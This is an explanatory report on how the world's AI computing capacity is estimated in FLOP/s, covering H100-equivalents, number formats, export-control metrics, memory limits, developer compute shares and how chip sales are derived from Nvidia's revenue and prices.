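# The World's Total Computing Capacity in FLOP/s: How It Is Estimated, Tracked and Projected

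## What the world total measures and who uses it

The world's total computing capacity is the number of arithmetic operations that all the computing hardware in service could perform in one second if every device ran at full speed. That hardware includes the chips in AI data centres, ordinary servers, phones, personal computers, game consoles and cars. Nobody measures the total directly, so researchers estimate it from sales figures, prices, chip specifications and many assumptions. Much of the recent work covers only the specialised AI chips in data centres, and the main public count of those comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. Epoch estimates that the AI chips sold up to the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 4 × 10^22 operations per second.

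### The terms

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Working out 1.5 × 2.0 + 0.25 takes two FLOP. Many chips do the multiplication and addition in a single step. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* displays data from Epoch AI, which counts that step as two FLOP because chipmakers usually do.

FLOP/s is the number of floating-point operations a device performs per second. The H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses this figure as its conversion factor. A person doing one operation per second would need about 63 million years to do what an H100 does in one second.

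The figure holds for one number format, FP8, which uses 8 bits per number. Shorter formats are less precise, since 8 bits can represent at most 256 different values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits. But halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's throughput, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The same H100 therefore does only about 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, and a world total given without its number format could be off by a factor of two or more.

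These are all peak figures, the most that a chip's specification allows. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips has a peak of 720 petaFLOP/s (720 × 10^15) in the 4-bit format FP4, or 10 petaFLOP/s per chip. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a real workload achieves. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a model to 111 benchmark runs and estimated 65% utilisation for the stages limited by arithmetic. At 65% the rack delivers 468 petaFLOP/s. It delivers much less when its chips are waiting for data from memory.

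An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed to do the parallel calculations used in AI. Examples include Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs. Epoch AI gives its totals in H100-equivalents (H100e), which compare other chips with Nvidia's H100. A TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. An NPU, or neural processing unit, is a small accelerator inside a phone or laptop processor. Manufacturers quote its speed in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second, usually on 8-bit integers. About fifty 40-TOPS NPUs would match the peak 8-bit speed of one H100.

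Shipments are the chips delivered in a given period, while installed stock is the number in service at a given moment. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped about 791,000 H100 and H200 chips in the third quarter of 2024 and 681,000 in the fourth. If buyers put them all into service immediately and none failed, the installed stock grew by about 1.47 million in those six months. If installation took three months, only the third-quarter shipments among these chips were running by the end of the year.

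### Capacity, use and training compute

Capacity, the number of operations hardware could perform each second, is easily confused with use and training compute. Use is the number it actually performs each second, which is always lower because chips wait for data, stand idle between jobs or have not yet been installed. Training compute is the total number of operations that went into making one model. It relates to capacity as distance relates to speed, so it is measured in FLOP rather than FLOP/s.

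Take a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Its capacity is 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s in FP8, and at 40% utilisation its use is 7.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The highest training estimate that Our World in Data showed on 2 December 2026 was about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The cluster would need 137 days for that many operations. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, running together at their peak, would need under seven hours. (Larger runs may exist already: about half of the notable models in the data have no estimate, and many of those are the newest leading ones.)

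### The current figure for AI chips

The figure of 20 million H100e comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), published on 20 May. At the H100's peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in 8-bit formats, that is 4.0 × 10^22 FLOP/s, or 40 zettaFLOP/s. The number of physical chips sold by then was also about 20 million. The two numbers match only because many chips weaker than an H100 happen to offset a smaller number of stronger ones.

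Epoch AI last updated the sales data on 24 November 2026, and by then the total was well above the 2025 figure. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published six days before the update, put the growth of 8-bit computing capacity at 2.6 times in a year. Sales up to the end of September 2025 came to about 16 million H100e, so if that year ended in September 2026, the total had reached about 42 million. A second estimate starts from sales in the last quarter of 2025, which were about 4 million H100e. The capacity that chipmakers sell each quarter has been growing 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and three more quarters at that pace would bring the total to about 39 million. About 40 million H100e, or 8 × 10^22 FLOP/s, is therefore a fair figure for autumn 2026, but it is extrapolated from rounded numbers and is less certain than the 20 million for 2025.

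This count leaves out a lot of hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers dedicated accelerators from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which make up the large majority of AI capacity, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds the Chinese designer Cambricon. Chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves are missing, as are Nvidia's gaming GPUs and its chips for self-driving cars. Epoch AI also rounds sales of the L40, a lower-grade data-centre GPU, down to zero because it lacks information. The records start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others. Phones, personal computers, consoles, cars and the ordinary processors in servers are out of scope.

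Other conventions raise the figure. Epoch AI counts chips once the seller has delivered them, even if they are not yet running, and does not subtract retired chips. The sales data are also uncertain, with the upper bound of most 90% intervals about twice the lower bound.

### What forecasters and governments do with the total

One use of the world total is to bound the largest possible training run. Running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 for 90 days at 40% utilisation would yield 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 130 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Nobody could do this, so the largest single site is a more realistic limit. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre in November 2026, has about 1.5 million H100e. On the same assumptions, it could perform 9 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the GPT-6 Astra figure. A developer could exceed that by spreading one run over several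 sites.

The world total also limits how long present trends can last. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while new chip capacity has grown 2.5 times a year. If total capacity keeps growing at that slower rate, the largest training run's share of it will double every year. Starting from 1/130, that share would reach 100% in about seven years, so one of the two growth rates has to change before then.

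Forecasters also want to know how many copies of a model could run at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* works through an example with Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open model on Epoch's capabilities index. To process one token (a word or part of a word), a model performs two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight it activates. A model with 30 billion active weights would therefore need 60 billion FLOP per token, plus more operations as the text it must look back over gets longer. Dividing the chips' FLOP/s by the FLOP per token gives a ceiling on tokens per second. The time the chips take to fetch the weights and stored context from memory sets another ceiling, and the lower of the two limits the speed.

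Epoch AI applied this calculation to the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI capacity. Those chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, but only 500 million per second with 128,000 input tokens, as in long tasks by AI agents. Epoch AI required a speed of at least 35 tokens per second for each user, so the chips could serve at most about 570 million users at once with the shorter inputs and 14 million with the longer ones.

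Those two answers are forty times apart for the same hardware, so a total in FLOP/s is not enough to determine the number of copies. In Li's figures, capacity for running AI agents also grew faster than 8-bit capacity, 4.6 times compared with 2.6 times in the same year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, projected that the world stock would grow from 10 million H100e to 100 million by the end of 2027, but it used memory bandwidth instead of operations to estimate how many AI research agents could run.

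Governments need chip counts to apply some trade rules. According to Epoch AI's summary, a US rule of January 2026 caps exports of Nvidia's H200 to China at 50% of the chip's cumulative US sales, so officials need to know how many H200s Nvidia has sold. The licensing policy also requires evidence that the exports will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to US customers. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* converts chip volumes into the memory and silicon wafers they consume, which offers a way to test this.

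Country totals help put smuggling estimates in proportion. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e of computing power was smuggled into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 H100e would be about a third of all the AI compute in the country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Several governments also impose obligations on models above a compute threshold, but those thresholds apply to training compute, so a country's or company's capacity in FLOP/s does not by itself trigger the obligations.

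### Who uses AI compute

In the May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30%. Those three and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together "probably" used less than half.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts the computing power available to a developer for research, training and inference (running finished models), whether it owns or rents the chips and however busy they are, so "use" has a looser meaning here than in the definition above. Each developer's share of the world total also depends on how many of the world's chips were running. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take two. The table compares both totals with the estimates for each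 developer in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September.

| Developer | H100e used, December 2025 (median) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% | 10% |
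| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% | 5% |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the larger total and 51% of the smaller, so "under half" depends on the delay being closer to one quarter than two. Reports from the cloud company CoreWeave give some support for the shorter delay. It said installation took about three months in May 2025 and weeks by the end of the year. But Nvidia may book a sale to a server maker well before any data centre receives the chips, which would make the delay longer. The estimates also leave out the chips that cloud companies use to offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services, which might add another 5% of the world total.

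Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Google owned about a quarter of the world total, but about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest runs recommender systems. Meta also uses much of its capacity to choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI does not attempt a full breakdown of the remaining compute, which probably goes to smaller language-model companies, open-weight models, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

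The leading developers could in principle still take over all this capacity, and their own has been growing faster. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world total. If those two growth rates continued, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. More recent spending figures are consistent with this. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 show Anthropic's compute spending growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Spending is an imperfect guide to capacity, however, since hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026.

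Once the spare capacity is gone, the leading developers' computing capacity can grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI estimates that fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

### The steps of an estimate

Any estimate of the total, whether for AI chips or for all hardware, involves the same six steps.

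1. **Unit.** Choose a number format and a measure. Moving from 8-bit to 16-bit numbers halves an H100's contribution.
2. **Scope.** Decide which devices belong in the total. The 20 million H100e contain no phones and no game consoles.
3. **Count.** Find out how many of each device manufacturers shipped, from their own statements or by dividing revenue by price. Sales of $100 billion at $25,000 a chip make 4 million chips.
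4. **Survival.** Subtract the devices that have gone out of service. If the stock triples every year, chips more than two years old hold at most a ninth of the capacity, so the assumed lifetime hardly matters. It matters far more for devices whose sales are flat.
5. **Check.** Compare the result with independent evidence, such as electricity. Twenty million chips at around 1,000 watts each would draw 20 gigawatts, and AI data centres had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts in late 2025.
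6. **Projection.** Apply a growth rate. Epoch AI has published 2.5 times a year for quarterly sales since 2024 and 3.3 times for total capacity since 2022. Over three years the lower rate multiplies a total by 16 and the higher one by 36.

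## Choosing a unit for adding up unlike chips

Adding up the capacity of different chips requires a single number format, and the choice of format can change the total by far more than the factor of two between 8 and 16 bits. The table multiplies each of the H100's peak speeds, as listed in Nvidia's specifications, by 20 million.

| Format | Peak per H100 (trillion FLOP/s) | 20 million H100s (FLOP/s) |
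|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 1,979 | 4.0 × 10^22 |
| FP16 | 989 | 2.0 × 10^22 |
| TF32 (a 19-bit stand-in for FP32) | 495 | 9.9 × 10^21 |
| FP32 | 67 | 1.3 × 10^21 |
| FP64, on the matrix units | 67 | 1.3 × 10^21 |
| FP64, on the general-purpose units | 34 | 6.8 × 10^20 |

Going from FP16 to FP32 divides the total by about 15 because the H100 does its low-precision work on tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices, which do not handle full FP32. Full FP32 work runs on the general-purpose units, which are far slower. From the top row to the bottom row, the total shrinks 58-fold. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by 64-bit speed, so comparing an 8-bit world total with a TOP500 figure introduces an error of roughly that size.

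The lower rows are also too high for the real stock, because the 20 million H100e represent a mixture of chips, many of them much worse than an H100 at 64-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's GB300 counts as 2.5 H100e, but its FP64 peak is under 1.5 trillion FLOP/s, a small fraction of an H100's. Google's TPUs have no FP64 hardware. Converting by the H100's ratios is therefore reasonable between 8 and 16 bits, where most AI chips follow the same pattern, but unreliable for the lower rows.

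### How H100-equivalents work

Epoch AI's formula for one type of chip is:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion)

"Dense" means the chip carries out every multiplication, even those by zero. The 8-bit operations can be floating-point (FP8) or integer (INT8), so older chips can be counted too. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has no FP8 circuits but can perform 624 trillion INT8 operations per second, so it counts as 0.32 H100e. A million A100s, a million H100s and a million GB300s add up to 0.32 + 1 + 2.5 million, or about 3.8 million H100e.

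A plain count of chips would miss improvements in the chips themselves. For example, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the total computing power of those shipments doubled.

Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it understands that 8-bit formats are now common in inference and in training at the major laboratories. It adds that the choice rarely affects the ratios between chips, since halving the bits usually doubles the speed of every chip. Switching from Epoch's earlier 16-bit version left the A100 and GB300 ratings unchanged, because their speeds and the H100's all doubled. But Google's TPU v4 runs no faster in 8 bits than in 16, so its rating fell from 0.28 H100e to 0.14. Amazon's Trainium3 runs almost four times as fast in 8 bits, so its rating rose from 0.68 to 1.27.

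An older total in 16-bit H100e can therefore be compared with a newer one in 8-bit H100e after only a small correction. If the totals are in FLOP/s, the 16-bit figure has to be doubled first.

### Total processing performance

US export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 in FP8 and almost the same in FP16, where it does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. If a chip's formats give different scores, the highest counts. The main threshold is 4,800, and the A100 is just above it at 4,992.

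Multiplying a chip's speed by the bit width stops a chipmaker from changing the chip's score just by quoting another format. It also ranks most chips in the same order as H100e does, except, again, those whose speed does not double when the bit width halves.

| Chip | 16-bit peak (trillion/s) | 8-bit peak (trillion/s) | H100e (8-bit) | TPP | TPP relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v5e | 197 | 394 | 0.20 | 3,152 | 0.20 |
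| Google TPU v4 | 275 | 275 | 0.14 | 4,400 | 0.28 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 624 | 0.32 | 4,992 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 15,832 | 1.00 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 671 | 2,517 | 1.27 | 20,136 | 1.27 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 60,000 | 3.8 |

Of the two older TPUs, the v5e is worth more in H100e, but the v4 is worth 40% more in TPP because its best score comes from 16-bit work. The GB300 gains in TPP from its 4-bit speed. Nvidia told DataCenterNews that Blackwell Ultra, the GB300's generation, has 1.5 times the performance of plain Blackwell in the company's 4-bit format. Its 8-bit speed did not rise, so a GB300 is worth the same in H100e as the GB200 it replaced.

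TPP works well for deciding whether a particular chip exceeds a threshold, but it is awkward for a world total. Each chip is counted in its own best number format, so the sum doesn't describe any job that all the chips could do together.

### Errors that double a total, or worse

Many wrong totals come from using a correct specification in the wrong place, often because of sparsity. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can skip half the multiplications if two of every four neighbouring weights in a model are zero, and the company's specification sheets often print the resulting doubled speed as the main figure. Most models do not meet this condition. The H100's doubled speed is 3,958 trillion FLOP/s in FP8 and 1,979 trillion in FP16, so 1,979 is both its dense FP8 speed and its sparse FP16 speed. A footnote reading "with sparsity", or a speed exactly twice the dense one, indicates a sparse figure.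 Using the sparse figure for the H100 alone understates the H100e of other chips. For example, dividing a TPUv7's speed by 3,958 instead of 1,979 gives 1.2 H100e instead of 2.3.

Relabeling integer speeds, given in TOPS, as FLOP/s causes errors. Epoch's formula deliberately adds INT8 to FP8, which is a sensible simplification for a total that is explicitly 8-bit. But the A100's 624 TOPS do not equal its speed in any floating-point format. Its peak is 312 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 and 19.5 trillion in FP32. The same mistake is easy to make with the ratings of NPUs in phones and laptops. Integer speed can also understate a chip's floating-point speed, as with the GB300, which does fewer than a tenth as many INT8 operations per second as FP8 ones. A figure in TOPS, or a speed given without a format, is a warning sign.

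Since Blackwell, Nvidia's headline figures have often been in FP4, which the H100 does not support. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a set of reference pages from a semiconductor research firm, lists the B200 at 9,000 trillion dense FP4 operations per second. Dividing that by the H100's 8-bit figure of 1,979 trillion gives 4.5 H100e, but the B200 is half as fast at 8 bits, so the correct value is about 2.3. The overcount is larger when a figure also assumes sparsity. A rack of 72 GB200s has a peak FP4 speed of 720 petaFLOP/s dense, or 1,440 with sparsity. Using the sparse figure would count the rack as 728 H100e, four times its dense FP8 value of 182.

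The last of these errors is miscounting the chips. A Blackwell GPU is one package containing two dies (pieces of silicon), and Nvidia has sometimes counted each die as a GPU. In October 2025 it announced shipments of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, which meant 3 million packages. Multiplying 6 million by the 2.5 H100e of a whole package gives 15 million H100e instead of 7.5 million. The extra 7.5 million would have equaled nearly half of all the AI computing power sold worldwide by then. Nvidia's product names can cause the same error, since it first announced its Vera Rubin rack as the NVL144, after the number of dies, and now calls it the NVL72. An average price or power draw per "GPU" that is half the expected figure suggests that the source is counting dies.

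### Memory and the links between chips

Even a total free of these errors counts only arithmetic, and much of what AI chips now do is limited more by memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis puts the H100's memory bandwidth at 3.35 terabytes per second. Suppose a model has 30 billion weights, each stored in one byte and all used for every token. To generate one token, an H100 needs about 9 milliseconds to read the weights from memory but only 0.03 milliseconds to do the arithmetic at peak speed. With one user, the arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time.

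Serving many users at once helps, because the chip can fetch a weight once and apply it to everyone's next token. If the weights were all it had to fetch, the chip would need about 300 simultaneous requests to keep its arithmetic units busy. But it must also keep each request's context in memory and read it again for every token. If each context takes up 1 gigabyte, the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory have room for 50 requests beside the weights. Reading all 80 gigabytes takes 24 milliseconds and yields 50 tokens, or about 2,100 tokens per second. The arithmetic for those tokens takes 1.5 milliseconds, so a fully loaded chip uses about 6% of its peak.

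Nvidia's H200 allows a fairly clean test of this reasoning. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, from the venture capital firm Wing VC, points out that the H200 is the same die as the H100 with more and faster memory. It has 141 gigabytes of memory, a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second and no extra FLOP/s, so it counts the same as an H100 in H100e. In the example above, it would hold 111 requests and produce about 3,800 tokens per second, 1.8 times as many as the H100. Wing VC reports a gain of up to 1.9 times on Llama 70B, an open model from Meta.

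Memory size can also determine whether a model fits on a set of chips. According to Wing VC, Llama 3.1 405B needs about 1,053 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Eight H200s can hold that, but eight H100s have only 640 gigabytes in total, so running the model on H100s requires using fewer bits per weight or splitting it across more machines.

Once a model is spread over several chips, the connections between them matter too. Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks (the experts) and send each token to only a few. Operators put different experts on different chips, so tokens have to travel between them. Nvidia's NVL72 racks join 72 GPUs with very fast links, while its HGX servers join eight. According to a benchmark summary on SemiWiki, a semiconductor forum, spreading the experts over 72 chips makes loading the weights much more efficient because more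 requests share each load. The advantage shrinks when the rack serves only a few requests very quickly, since that work stays within eight chips anyway.

US regulators have partly accepted the point about memory. The January 2026 rule on H200 exports to China caps each chip at a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 is below both limits, while the B200 exceeds them with a TPP of 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second.

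### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI responded to the objection with an index that scores chips by how much inference they can do. *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026), published on 9 November, compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s, and its unit is one GB300 instead of one H100. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026), a company blog article, describes the approach. The index models a fixed workload of long AI agent tasks and estimates how much of it each chip could handle. It distinguishes three quantities that trade off against each other: the number of simultaneous requests per chip, the speed of each request, and the total tokens per second per chip. The scores are modelled estimates, so they depend on the chosen workload as well as the hardware.

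Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 has roughly 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 on these agent tasks. It counts as only 2.5 H100e by 8-bit arithmetic, so FLOP/s understates its advantage about tenfold. The index also gives a GB300 in a 72-GPU rack about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-GPU server. Both contain the same Blackwell Ultra silicon, so this gap comes mainly from the links between GPUs.

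Measurements give the 25-fold figure some support. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, replays recorded sessions of coding agents on real hardware and measures how many agents a system can serve while keeping each one fast enough. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a 20-fold lead for the GB300 over Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. The benchmark's main score is agents per megawatt, while Epoch's figure is for capacity per chip, so the two results agree only roughly.

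Li combined the index with Epoch's chip sales data and estimated that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold per year. Since 8-bit capacity grew only 2.6-fold, the average H100e in the stock became about 1.8 times as good at running agents within a year.

A change in the mix of chips could produce that by itself. By the figures above, a GB300 does ten times as much agent work per H100e as an H100. In a hypothetical stock of only those two chips, the average would rise 1.8-fold if the GB300s' share of 8-bit capacity went from 30% to 62%. If the share then rose to 100%, the average would rise only another 1.5-fold. So the gap between 4.6 and 2.6 may not last. It will persist only if later generations of chips also improve their memory and links faster than their arithmetic.

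The index has a weakness that FLOP/s does not, because a chip's inference capacity depends on how the chip is used. Nexithon Technologies cites results from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 per user. With five requests, the same class of system produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 per user. Total output varied 61-fold with no change in peak FLOP/s, and the relevant figure depends on how long users will wait.

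Software and storage also affect how much output a chip produces. WEKA, a storage company, and the cloud provider Nebius tested a server with eight B300s on recorded coding sessions. Adding shared storage for the models' context left the server's FLOP/s unchanged but gave 3.7 times as many output tokens per GPU-hour, because the chips had been spending much of their time recomputing context they had already processed. WEKA sells such storage, so the test probably shows it in a favourable setting. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes a benchmark that reruns its tests continuously instead of publishing one fixed result for each chip.

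Peak FLOP/s can also overstate a larger chip's advantage, the reverse of the GB300 result. In guidance from Amazon's cloud business that Nexithon Technologies reproduces, an H100 has about eight times the peak 8-bit FLOP/s of Nvidia's small L4 chip but only about 3.5 times the throughput. The guidance uses the L4 as the baseline for small models, which may not fully use an H100. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that the balance between arithmetic, memory bandwidth and memory size varies substantially across kinds of agent work, so an index built on a different workload could rank the chips differently.

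### Where FLOP/s is still the better measure

Arithmetic is much more often the limit in training than in generating text, because a training run processes many thousands of tokens together and uses each weight that a chip fetches in many calculations. The main complication is reinforcement learning, in which a model generates long attempts at a task and learns from the results. Generating those attempts is inference and has the same memory limits. Reading a long prompt is the part of inference that depends mostly on arithmetic, because the chip can process many of the prompt's tokens at once.

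FLOP/s figures are also available for nearly every device. Phones, consoles and ordinary servers all have peak speeds, though working them out takes some effort. Most of these devices could not hold a large model in memory, so an index of agent workloads would make little sense for them, and a total that includes them has to use arithmetic operations as its common unit. An H100's peak has not changed since Nvidia launched it and does not depend on the software it runs, so totals from different years remain comparable. Epoch AI calls operations per second "the single most useful metric" because AI chips exist to perform operations, though it accepts that the metric is an imperfect proxy based on specifications.

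## Counting data-centre AI chips from company accounts

Chipmakers rarely publish how many AI chips they have sold, but those with listed shares have to publish their revenue. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI therefore gets the number of chips by division:

chips sold = revenue from a chip model ÷ average price of that model

Company accounts give revenue only for whole divisions and omit chip prices, so most of the work is splitting that revenue between chip models and finding out what customers paid. Google, Amazon and Huawei disclose less, so their chip counts have to be calculated from other data. *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, by Josh You, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman, provides the results as a downloadable file that is updated daily.

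### Nvidia's revenue and prices

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter, split into compute and networking. Compute includes GPUs, the CPUs that go with them, and a little software and cloud rental. The chip count excludes networking revenue, which comes from the switches and cables between chips.

| Nvidia's fiscal period | Data-centre revenue | Compute revenue |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 – January 2023 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion |
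| February 2023 – January 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion |
| February 2024 – January 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
| February – October 2025 | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion |

The 2022 compute figure is partly a guess, because Nvidia had not yet reported compute revenue separately. Errors in it have little effect on the total, since 42% of the table's $264 billion of compute revenue came in the last nine months. Software and cloud rental brought in about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion in compute revenue in 2024, and Epoch's model treats 95% to 99% of compute revenue as hardware.

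Nvidia does not regularly break this revenue down by chip, but its executives often give partial figures on earnings calls. They said Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and nearly 70% of compute revenue in the following quarter. By the quarter to October, the B300 made up two-thirds of Blackwell revenue. Where Nvidia has given no breakdown, the model groups similar chips, counting H200s with H100s and B100s with B200s.

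Prices are harder to estimate because Nvidia publishes no price list and large customers negotiate discounts. The B200 is a typical case. In March 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it would cost "30, 40 thousand dollars". Its parts and assembly cost about $6,400, which implies a price of $25,000 to $32,000 at Nvidia's usual profit margins. SemiAnalysis puts a full rack of 72 at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, but some of that counts as networking revenue. Networking was 18% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at the time, and subtracting the full 18% leaves $36,000 to $40,000 per GPU.

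When Nvidia sells complete servers, its revenue also includes parts other than the chips. One parts estimate puts the price of an eight-GPU H100 server at 38% more than the price of its GPUs. If Nvidia sold every chip that way, dividing its revenue by the bare chip price would give far too many chips. But companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble many of the servers, and Nvidia isn't paid for the parts it doesn't make. A 2023 article suggests that Nvidia's own H100 servers brought in only about 20% of its data-centre revenue, which would make the distortion much smaller. Epoch AI widened its price ranges to allow for the distortion rather than trying to measure it. For a B200 in a rack system, it uses $33,000 to $42,000, which it calls "a somewhat unprincipled widening" of a narrower range.

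### One quarter worked through

Nvidia disclosed enough about the quarter from February to April 2025 to estimate its revenue by chip type. Sales of the H20, the weakened chip for China, were $4.6 billion, or about 13% of compute revenue, so total compute revenue was about $35 billion. Removing 3% for software and cloud leaves $34 billion. Blackwell's 70% share of that is $23.8 billion. Subtracting Blackwell and the H20 leaves $5.6 billion for the H100 and H200.

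| Chip | Revenue | Price range | Central price | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (B200) | $23.8 billion | $33,000–42,000 | $37,200 | 640,000 | 1,600,000 |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $10,000–13,000 | $11,400 | 400,000 | 60,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $5.6 billion | $22,000–30,000 | $25,600 | 220,000 | 220,000 |
| Total | $34.0 billion | | | 1,260,000 | 1,880,000 |

The H20s make up about a third of the chips but only 3% of the computing power. A large error in their number would distort the chip count but barely change the total in FLOP/s, which depends almost entirely on the Blackwell row.

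Nvidia's fiscal quarters do not match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI reassigns sales to calendar quarters by assuming a steady rate within each fiscal quarter. The first calendar quarter of 2025 includes January from the previous fiscal quarter, plus February and March from this one. The previous quarter's $11 billion of Blackwell revenue corresponds to about 296,000 chips, a third of which is 99,000. Two-thirds of this quarter's 640,000 chips is 427,000. The total is about 525,000 Blackwells, close to the median of 521,000 in Epoch AI's January 2026 table.

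### How Monte Carlo simulation produces the range

The $23.8 billion would have bought between 570,000 Blackwells at the highest price in the range and 720,000 at the lowest. The revenue share and the hardware share are also uncertain. Combining all the worst cases would exaggerate the total uncertainty, because the errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction.

Monte Carlo simulation deals with this by repeating the calculation many times with random inputs. One run might use a hardware share of 97%, a Blackwell share of 68% and a price of $35,000, which gives 660,000 chips. The next might use 96%, 71% and $41,000, which gives 582,000. The median result is the estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the 90% interval. Prices are drawn from a log-normal distribution, so a price at least 1.1 times the median price is as likely as one at or below the median price divided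 by 1.1.

For Blackwell in the first calendar quarter of 2025, the interval runs from 444,000 to 609,000, or from about 15% below the median to 17% above it. The price range alone would give an interval from about 11% below to 13% above, so price accounts for most of the uncertainty.

The simulation accounts only for the uncertainty entered into it. If the true average price were outside the assumed range of $33,000 to $42,000, the simulation would still produce an interval, but it would be too high or too low. Detecting that error requires a figure from outside the model.

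### Nvidia's own count

In October 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang gave figures equivalent to 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwell GPUs shipped outside China. These totals count packages instead of dies. For the same period, the model estimated 4.3 million Hopper GPUs and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs.

The model's total of 6.8 million chips is very close to Huang's 7 million. The gap in computing power is wider because the model overestimated the number of weaker chips and underestimated the number of stronger ones. If a Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100e, the model's total is 10.7 million H100e and Huang's is 11.5 million, so the model was 7% low.

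The Hopper figure is also a weaker test than it looks. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 the researchers found a bug that had been applying higher prices than they intended. Fixing it raised their estimate above the number of Hoppers Nvidia had disclosed, so they raised their price assumptions, which brought the total back to almost its earlier level. Using the disclosure this way is reasonable, but it can't independently confirm an estimate it helped to set.

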